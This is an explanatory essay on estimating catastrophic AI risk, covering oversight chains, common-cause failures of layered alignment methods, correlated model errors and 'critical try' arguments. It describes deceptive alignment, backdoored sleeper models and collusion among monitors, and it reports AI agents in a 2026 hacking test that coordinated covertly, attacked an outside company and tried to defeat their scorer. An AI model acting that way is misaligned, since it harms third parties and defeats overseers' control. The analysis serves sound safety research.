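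According to Aird (2020) in *What is existential security?*, lasting safety in Ord's sense requires a yearly risk that either keeps trending downwards or is extremely low and stable. A downward trend alone is not quite enough, as the slowly falling hazard shows. Aird suggests that the risk could fall without ever-increasing effort if people built institutions that kept working for later generations, or if technology reached a ceiling and stopped producing new dangers. Such a ceiling would end step hazards, but not the state hazards left by earlier steps.

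In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises reliance on such a fall. He begins with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, so at a risk of 20% the future is worth only four times as much as one century. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.8% would be worth the same. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it, but the expected future that the project might save is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

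The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the project is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries before the drop, the project is worth only 0.4 of a century, mainly because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safer period. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the project is worth 1.6 centuries. The benefit is therefore enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny.

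Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both high risk now and much lower risk later. Ord blames today's risk on powerful technology, but future technology will be even more powerful, which seems to point towards more risk. Ord answers that humanity can become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as one of those countries has now. He thinks risk would have to fall by much more than that could explain.

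Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that this model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but they have little incentive to do so when much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

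Over very long periods, the risk per century must be even lower, as an online *Summary* of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains. An action can raise humanity's chance of lasting another billion years by one percentage point only if the resulting chance is at least 1%. For the chance to be that high, a constant risk per century would have to be below about one in two million.

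A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that it is strange to assume that risk stays constant, because a larger population should be harder to wipe out. If humanity lived in three settlements that each had an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all three would be one in 1,000. Independence seems plausible for asteroids but less so for AI, since all three settlements might depend on the same system.

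Thorstad's objections are a good reason not to assume a large fall in risk, but they do not show that risk will stay high. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could itself end the dangerous period by helping to manage the other risks. That possibility matters a great deal here, but it does not justify ignoring the hazard of developing such an AI, because a badly aligned system would not provide that help. Assessors should name whatever they expect to reduce the hazard, then repeat the calculation without it. The chance of surviving five generations is 82% if the hazard starts at 10% and halves each time, but 59% if it stays at 10%.

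### Chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Some plans for aligning very capable systems involve several steps that must all succeed. People would use a weak system they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one, and then use that system to oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They calculate the chance that the whole chain succeeds by multiplying the chances for the separate steps:

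P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

To estimate these chances, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In three, an overseer faced an opponent: the social deduction game Mafia, a code inspection game and a simulated attempt to keep an AI system under control. The fourth was a debate with a model as judge. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated d points below an opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) chance of winning. A player 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven. They then measured how skill in each role rose with a model's general ability, as rated on a public leaderboard.

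Dividing a capability gap between overseer and opponent into more steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that skill at a game rises one point for each point of general ability, and that overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. An overseer facing an opponent with 400 points more general ability then has a 50% chance of success in a single step. With two steps, each has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With four steps, each has an 85% chance, but the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If overseers have no built-in advantage, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the overall chance of success from 9% to 6%.

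For each of their real games, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% in the control simulation, 10.0% in code inspection, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The chances generally fell as the gap widened.

The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the 13.5% in Mafia could reflect more skill at oversight than the debate figure does. The trends were somewhat more encouraging. In three of the games, including debate, greater general ability improved overseers more than their opponents, but in code inspection it helped the opponents more.

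These percentages are not forecasts of whether people will keep control of advanced AI. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real oversight, and that they told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to. Their measure of general ability is also imperfect. The most important limit for the product formula is that they tested single steps and assumed the steps were independent.

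The formula is exact if each probability is the chance of success at that step given success at all the earlier ones. But testing a step on its own may not measure this. For example, a system with a small flaw might pass one check and then be a worse overseer at the next, so errors build up along the chain. Dependence between steps can also raise the overall chance of success, as when a single fact decides the outcome for every generation.

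Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of their experiments will provide an estimate of the chance that a powerful AI system escapes control. The half-life formula could then show how that risk grows if developers repeat the process. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists attempts to quantify the leading control strategies' chance of success as promising research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead offers a protocol with formal guarantees for AI agents that act in a sequence of steps. It uses conformal methods, which set limits from past cases and usually assume future cases will be similar. That assumption is easier to defend for the next action of a familiar system than for the first action of a much more capable successor.

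## How much protection several imperfect methods give together

The developer in the invented example could respond to the assessors' 20% doubt by adding a second alignment method, so that the system would go wrong only if both methods failed. Engineers call this layered protection, or defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for example, has surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. The psychologist James Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes his model for hospitals. Every barrier has holes that open and close at random, and a patient comes to harm when the holes in all the slices line up.

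Layered protection needs only one layer to hold, so extra layers should reduce the risk, whereas a chain of AI overseers needs every step to succeed. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times, making them far safer than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten always failed together, the single technique would be safer. In the Swiss cheese picture, the holes line up by chance, which encourages people to assume independence, but a common cause can also line them up.

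### Failures with a shared cause

Two cooling pumps in the same basement give little protection against losing cooling in a flood, because the water can disable both. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

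The simplest model that nuclear engineers use is the beta-factor model, which divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share β of them comes from a cause that disables every layer, and the rest affect each layer separately. If each of n layers fails with probability p, then

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that every layer fails for its own reasons. Suppose five layers each fail 20% of the time. If they are independent, all five fail 0.2⁵ of the time, or 0.03%. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the second is 0.18⁵, or 0.02%. The total is about 2%, more than 60 times the figure for independent layers.

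| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

Extra layers shrink only the second term, so the risk never falls below 2%. A developer who already has five layers would gain almost nothing from a sixth. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would cut the risk to about 1%.

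PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, part of a manual for reliability software, points out that the model allows only for single failures and the failure of the whole group. A cause that defeated three layers out of five would therefore count as defeating all five, making the estimate too pessimistic. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two layers failing together, three layers failing together, and so on.

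A larger problem for AI is finding a value for β. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from the operating records of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for alignment methods. Testing does not help much either when failures are rare. If two methods each fail independently once in 10,000 uses, they should fail together once in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that the joint failure rate is no higher than this would take 300 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that has to be extremely reliable.

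Assessors therefore have to judge β from what the methods have in common. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats components as liable to fail together if they are similar in ways such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two alignment methods look similar in much the same way if one company applies both to the same model, uses the same data and checks the results with the same tests.

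In the invented example, the developer adds a second method, which the assessors are also 80% confident will hold in real use. They judge that half of each method's failures would have a cause that defeats both, such as a kind of situation that neither training nor testing covered. The chance of both failing from a shared cause is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Each method also has a 10% chance of failing from a separate cause, which adds a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance that both fail. The total is about 11%, compared with 4% if the methods were independent and 20% if they always failed together.

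The second method is still worth having because it removes nearly half of the risk, but a third method of the same kind would lower the 11% only to about 10%. The developer would do better to replace the second method with one that fails 40% of the time for entirely unrelated reasons, because the chance of both failing would then be 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. This is why Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as the rest.

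The calculation also assumes that each method works as well in combination as it does alone. That may not be true when both methods train the same network, because later training can undo the effects of earlier training. The calculation also keeps the single-fact reading for both methods, so the 11% covers all five generations.

### Which alignment methods share failure modes

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods to see which would fail under the same conditions. Four of them appeared earlier: human feedback, AI feedback, debate, and representation engineering, an interpretability method that strengthens or weakens a concept inside the network. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor, such as a person, teaches a more capable system in the hope that it will outperform its teacher. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, trains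 a new system on the combined results, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

The comparison of these methods covered seven general failure modes. The first is a high safety tax, which is the money or performance a developer gives up to use a method. If the tax is too high, developers will skip the method. The second is that a method may break down when systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. The third is deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals. It may appear early in training and undermine later training. The fourth is that AI systems that should check each other may collude. The fifth is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on something like insecure code. The sixth is that judging an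 answer is not much easier than producing one, and the seventh is that a system generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

In the version Dung and Mai published in July 2026, their table gives these verdicts, where "yes" means that the method is vulnerable:

| Method | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
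|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
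| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback has five failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same five, plus collusion, so adding either to human feedback protects against none of its weaknesses. The three methods share these failure modes because they all start with a model pretrained on a large amount of text and then train it on judgements of its answers. Unfortunately, they are also among the methods that need the fewest resources and are easiest to combine.

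Some experimental evidence suggests that such methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against hostile prompts could all fail to remove the misbehaviour, even in combination. But the researchers had planted the flaw, so the experiment does not show how often such flaws would arise on their own.

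Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Deception could defeat representation engineering, and debate is meant to expose it. Unlike debate, representation engineering does not depend on judging answers or on several AI systems staying honest with each other. Dangerous generalisation is the only definite weakness the table lists for both.

Dung and Mai call this combination a potentially large opportunity if the two methods are compatible, but a "no" in one row does not always cancel a "yes" in the other. The exception is the safety tax, because adding a cheap method does not make an expensive one cheaper. If debate turned out to be too expensive, the developer would probably drop it and lose the protection against deception, however cheap representation engineering was. Scientist AI and representation engineering face the same problem. They have no definite failure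 mode in common, but someone would still have to pay for Scientist AI. Dung and Mai suggest that well-funded public projects might be better placed to do so than companies in a race.

Some details of the table are also uncertain because the published text contradicts them. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. That would give it four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering. They also count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear. In their discussion, they describe representation engineering as prone only to deception, but the table and their earlier analysis also include dangerous generalisation. None of these differences affects the finding about human feedback and the two methods closely related to it.

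Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They reasoned about what would probably happen in conditions nobody has observed yet, and their list of failure modes is not exhaustive. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and other safeguards that act after training, which may have quite different weaknesses.

The table can't be used to estimate β because it contains no probabilities. Two methods might share five failure modes that are all very unlikely to arise, or one that is almost certain to. Even under a condition that threatens both methods, one might fail while the other works.

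### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Software engineers have measured shared failures directly. One way to make a program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately and combine the versions' answers by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for the same missile-defence problem without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs.

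The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 23 models, with tools from five suppliers, to write 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs needed the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in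 all three languages and in programs written with tools from several suppliers.

Nobody needs to copy anyone else for this to happen. Ron and colleagues cite theoretical work by Eckhardt and Lee, who argued that programmers working from the same specification will tend to misread the same parts of it. Some situations are simply harder than others. Suppose that one situation in five is hard, and that each of two methods fails in 80% of the hard situations and 5% of the easy ones. Each method then fails 20% of the time overall. Even if the methods are independent within each kind of situation, both fail in

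0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13%

of all situations. An assessor who simply multiplied 20% by 20% would expect 4%.

Voting still helped in the new experiment. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. However, one terrible program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs can outvote it. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and the worst on 419, so most of them must have failed on nearly the same inputs. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones, much as the beta-factor model would predict.

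Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the benefit of combining several programs with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. They used twelve models to write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the expected improvement. Groups of three achieved 43%, and groups of programs from a single model less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. The researchers also inspected the programs by hand and found that programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying fault.

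These figures allow a rough check on the invented example. If the two methods failed independently, adding the second would lower the chance of failure from 20% to 4%. With the assumed overlap, the chance falls to 11%, so the second method achieves 56% of that reduction. If it achieved only 43%, as the groups of three did, the chance of failure would be about 13%. The comparison is loose, because a vote among three programs fails when any two agree on a wrong answer, while protection in the example fails only if both methods do. Still, assuming that half the failures are shared does not look especially pessimistic.

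Language models also share mistakes on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the mean squared error by only 15% if the errors have pairwise correlations of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlations are 0.2.

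Better models may offer even less diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a problem for plans in which one AI system checks another, since people are likely to rely on such checks most when they can no longer spot the mistakes themselves.

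Part of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, because some wrong answers are tempting whichever model is answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges this problem. To account for it, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often each pair of models chooses the same wrong answer to a question with how often the other models do.

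The way people run a model can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when a model answered each question independently, but did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one model. Developers can remove shared causes of this kind fairly easily by varying the seeds and prompts.

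All these experiments measured mistakes in programming, forecasting or answering questions. Missing a geometrical detail is not misalignment, so we cannot assume that the same correlations hold for alignment methods. But the experiments do show that different suppliers and separate development are weak evidence that systems fail independently.

### Copies that fail together

An incident in July 2026 is closer to alignment. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which ran on more than one model and were meant to be isolated from each other. Some found a way to communicate and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents'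 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board after the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly took part.

The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Any training they had received against such behaviour failed in hundreds of them at about the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* mentions one agent that refused to take part, but a safeguard that needed most of the agents to refuse would have failed.

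The counts do not measure how often a copy of these models would misbehave by itself. Many of the agents on the board had received impossible tasks, and the rest of the tens of thousands of agents never joined it. The agents also influenced each other, so similar training was only part of the reason they acted alike. This influence makes it riskier for a developer to use copies of a model to monitor one another, because copies that may already share a weakness could also spread a failure by communicating.

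### Can secrecy keep safeguards independent?

Perhaps the most worrying shared cause of failure is a deliberate attack, because a sufficiently capable misaligned system might defeat all the safeguards together. The AI researcher Beren Millidge accepts this danger but thinks it is limited, because the system will not know exactly which safeguards it faces and cannot realistically find out without setting off an alarm. Developers can combine methods that shape a system's goals, limits on its abilities, and barriers that contain it. The limits on its abilities would also make it less able to attack the other safeguards.

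This is a good reason to keep some safeguards secret and to vary them. A fifth safeguard may still catch a system that knows about the other four. But the argument applies only to failures that require the system to plan around its safeguards. If two training methods both generalise badly to an unfamiliar situation, they will fail together even if the system doesn't know about either.

The Hugging Face incident tests the rest of the argument, since the agents did not know how the automated scorer would judge them. According to the investigators, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents drew conclusions from a published paper about the test and then worked together to learn more. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An alarm that stops one copy may therefore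 be a weak deterrent if the other copies can learn from what happened to it.

Not knowing how they would be scored held the agents back somewhat. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat that check. But their uncertainty also gave them a reason to attack an outside company. Secrecy about safeguards can delay a system that is trying to get past them, and it can also motivate the system to steal the details.

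Secrecy would have to be almost perfect to justify multiplying the safeguards' failure rates. Suppose that five safeguards each fail 20% of the time, independently, against a system that does not know about them, but that all five fail if the system learns how they work. With perfect secrecy, the chance that all five fail is 0.03%. If the system has even a 1% chance of learning enough to defeat them all, the total rises to about 1%, nearly all of it from the possible leak.

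## When a failure of alignment becomes a catastrophe

Even if both of the developer's alignment methods fail, people might notice and correct the failure before it causes a catastrophe. The assessors put the chance of a joint failure at 11%. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they also need two conditional probabilities: the chance that nobody notices a joint failure before it does serious damage, and the chance that people cannot then reverse the damage.

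Suppose the assessors think that 60% of joint failures would go unnoticed until they did serious damage, and that people could not reverse the damage in half of those cases. A joint failure would then be irreversible 30% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is

0.11 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.3%

This assumes that people can correct every failure they notice in time. If they could not correct 10% of those failures, the 30% would become 34% and the probability of catastrophe would be 3.7%.

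Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can correct a failure only if they notice it, have enough time to respond, and have a workable way to stop the system. A company might have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. A shutdown might also come too late to undo effects that have spread.

The 30% is an average over systems of very different ability, because the 11% covers all five generations. Suppose that a failure is equally likely to first appear in any of the five, and that the chance that it is irreversible is 5% in the first generation and 10%, 20%, 45% and 70% in the next four. The average is 30%, but assessors who had studied only the first generation would expect 5%.

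### Disasters from which people can recover

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a disaster from the chance of recovering from it. They use "catastrophe" for any civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, including one from which people recover. If we call that a disaster instead, their identity is

P(permanent loss) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

Permanent loss means human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment. Q is the chance that people avoid all three after a disaster, so 1 − Q is the chance that a disaster leads to permanent loss. Survival alone doesn't count as recovery, because the survivors might have lost control for good. The last term covers routes to permanent loss that involve no disaster, such as gradual disempowerment.

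The identity follows from the rules of probability, whether or not the events are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for its terms. The invented example sets the last term to zero, which is optimistic. If the assessors gave gradual disempowerment a 1% chance, the total would rise from 3.3% to 4.3%. Better alignment methods might do little to reduce that 1%, because people could become dependent on systems that did exactly what they were told.

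A safeguard can reduce the risk of permanent loss even if people are less likely to recover from the disasters that still happen. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% and people would recover from 70% of disasters, so the chance of permanent loss is 3%. A new safeguard prevents most of the milder disasters and a few of the worst. The chance of a disaster falls to 4%, and although people would recover from only half of those that remain, the chance of permanent loss falls to 2%.

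### Only one chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will have one chance to align the first AI system able to take control from them. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but once a system is strong enough to take over, the same mistake could leave nobody able to try again. This is a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure people cannot correct.

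A plan for correcting mistakes can fail if a mistake disables the means of correction. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander that could receive new software from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Developers rely on retraining and shutdown to correct mistakes in an AI system, and a misaligned system might have reasons to disable both.

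Yudkowsky also describes the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not reproduce the whole journey. Yudkowsky expects AI developers to face the same difficulty with far less understanding of what they are building.

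On this view, even ordinary engineering difficulty could be fatal. Some researchers who hope that alignment will be fairly easy compare it to building a steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Pumps don't need brakes, and Cugnot's vehicle had none. It reportedly hit a wall. Someone who had to build the first such vehicle correctly or die could have drawn on seventy years of experience with steam, but that experience would not have taught them how to stop a vehicle. Similarly, a developer might fix every fault in one AI system and then train a stronger one that can hide its faults from the tests. The new faults might be easy to fix with a little experimenting, but the developer would not get the chance to experiment.

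The comparison depends on how different each new system is from the last. A vehicle is a different kind of machine from a pump, but the next AI system may be only a somewhat larger version of the current one. Developers would then have many tries under similar conditions before the critical try. A new fault would still be possible at any step, but not necessarily likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* distinguishes having only one try from being likely to fail it. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but almost nobody worries about it. The first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded because engineers had learned enough from safer work under similar conditions. Yudkowsky uses the German invasion of France in 1940 as another example of a single try, but a commenter on *Irretrievability* replied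 that Germany also had a single try and succeeded. The argument for expecting failure therefore also needs the premise that developers cannot learn enough about alignment while they can still correct mistakes.

### How much people can learn beforehand

Several AI researchers expect to learn a lot before a failure becomes catastrophic. The comments on *Irretrievability* quote Paul Christiano, who thinks experiments and trial and error will provide much of the feedback developers need, and Sam Marks, who suggests that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. The attack on Hugging Face was a similar warning, because it was serious but left people able to investigate.

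Yudkowsky's defenders answer that nobody denies developers will learn something, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. One compares this to selling paintings to pay the rent, where some income may not be enough. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that developers will learn too little. Another commenter notes that no argument in *Irretrievability* could settle how much of what they learn will carry over to stronger systems.

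Gradual deployment helps if a flaw becomes visible while people can still correct it. Suppose a system's ability is measured from 0 to 100, a flaw first appears at level 60, and people can no longer correct failures at level 70 or above. A developer who advances five levels at a time will see at least one flawed system while it is still correctable, but one who advances 20 levels at a time might go straight from 55 to 75. If the system hides the flaw until it has a real chance of taking control, however, the flaw will first appear at level 70, and smaller steps will give no warning.

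This is why Yudkowsky's side does not find steady progress very reassuring. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that even if failures go gradually from correctable to fatal, alignment methods still have to work both before and after that change. Gradual progress should still make success more likely, because smaller steps leave the earlier and later systems with more in common, but it can't guarantee that the important difference between them is small.

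People also have to act on the warnings they get. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that a public that distrusts experts and cannot agree on the facts may dismiss an incident that would once have united it. A developer under pressure might also train away the visible symptom of each failure and leave the cause in place, so that the system would look safer after repeated failures even though the danger remained.

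A more hopeful argument is that people could avoid a takeover without exceptional competence. Training on huge amounts of human writing may give a system a good understanding of what its supervisors want, and a modest amount of further training might then be enough to make it do that. While systems have roughly human ability, simple checks could help, such as hostile testing and using AI to monitor other systems for dangerous behaviour. If these worked, aligned systems might soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could help with alignment research, monitoring and computer security. All these safeguards would be imperfect, but they could still prevent a takeover.

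That argument relies on some luck. Developers would have to get aligned systems of roughly human ability before anyone built much stronger ones, and a large number of aligned systems would have to be able to prevent the damage that a few misaligned ones could do. The argument is a good reason not to be certain of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* identifies three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. In the invented example, the first question mainly affects the 11%, and the other two mainly affect the 30%. Someone who expects clear warnings and effective responses might replace the 30% with 5%, which gives a 0.55% probability of catastrophe. Someone who expects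 the first visible failure to be fatal might use 90%, which gives 9.9%.

Much of this disagreement comes from different views about how fast AI will progress. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces the book's argument to a story from the 2000s, in which an AI's values change beyond recognition as it rapidly improves itself. Slower progress would give people more time to notice such changes, although they could still miss them.

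Someone can accept that there will be a critical try without expecting near-certain failure. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill replies that the book claims a much higher chance than 10%, and that he had disputed that stronger claim.

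### When one misaligned system is enough

A world with many AI systems might survive a few misaligned ones. Carlsmith's analysis starts with the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which a system has if, roughly, it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. If a single system has this advantage, one failure of alignment is enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any system from gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it.

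The rest of the world would probably need AI to defend itself against a misaligned system. Stopping a superhuman hacker might require a superhuman security system, and an army might need AI to resist another army that uses it. Together, these defensive systems could be powerful enough to take over, even if none of them could alone. A catastrophe would then require them to coordinate, so people could reduce the risk by limiting communication between the systems and relying partly on tools that do not pursue goals.

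Misaligned systems might also take control from people without coordinating with each other. Several could try to gain power at about the same time because a war gave them all an opportunity, or because one system's attempt led others to seek a share. If the attempts came months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one before the next.

Whether a shared cause of misalignment raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how many misaligned systems a catastrophe requires. Suppose 100 developers each have a system with a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is misaligned is 63%, but the probability that most are misaligned is almost zero. If a shared cause means that either all 100 are misaligned or none are, both probabilities are 1%. Variety among systems therefore reduces the risk if people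 can contain a few misaligned ones, but increases it if one is enough to cause a catastrophe. Variety among safeguards reduces the risk even then, because a catastrophe requires all of them to fail.

### Values that are almost right

An AI system could also have most of the values people want it to have. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful system could create a worthless future by optimising for a slightly altered version of what humans value. In one of his examples, a system with every human value except a dislike of repetition might fill the future with copies of one excellent experience.

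*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim for an AI system with an incomplete objective. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. The system's objective, or proxy, includes only some of these attributes. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources that the system can always use to increase an attribute in the proxy.

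They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limits such as users' attention. Revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement. The total first rises to 20, when all four values are 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to about 14. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the objective is safe.

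Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome's final value can drop below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that the system keeps optimising the same incomplete objective. Under these conditions, the result holds for any choice of included attributes and any optimisation method.

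A system that takes account of everything that matters can still fail if it gives something the wrong importance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards its real goal. Suppose that the goal is worth 100 points but reaching it takes the system out of action for 100 steps, while waiting at the useful state mistakenly earns 5 points a step, or 5% of the goal's value. Pursuing the goal earns only about 1 point a step, so the system does better by waiting forever and never reaching the goal.

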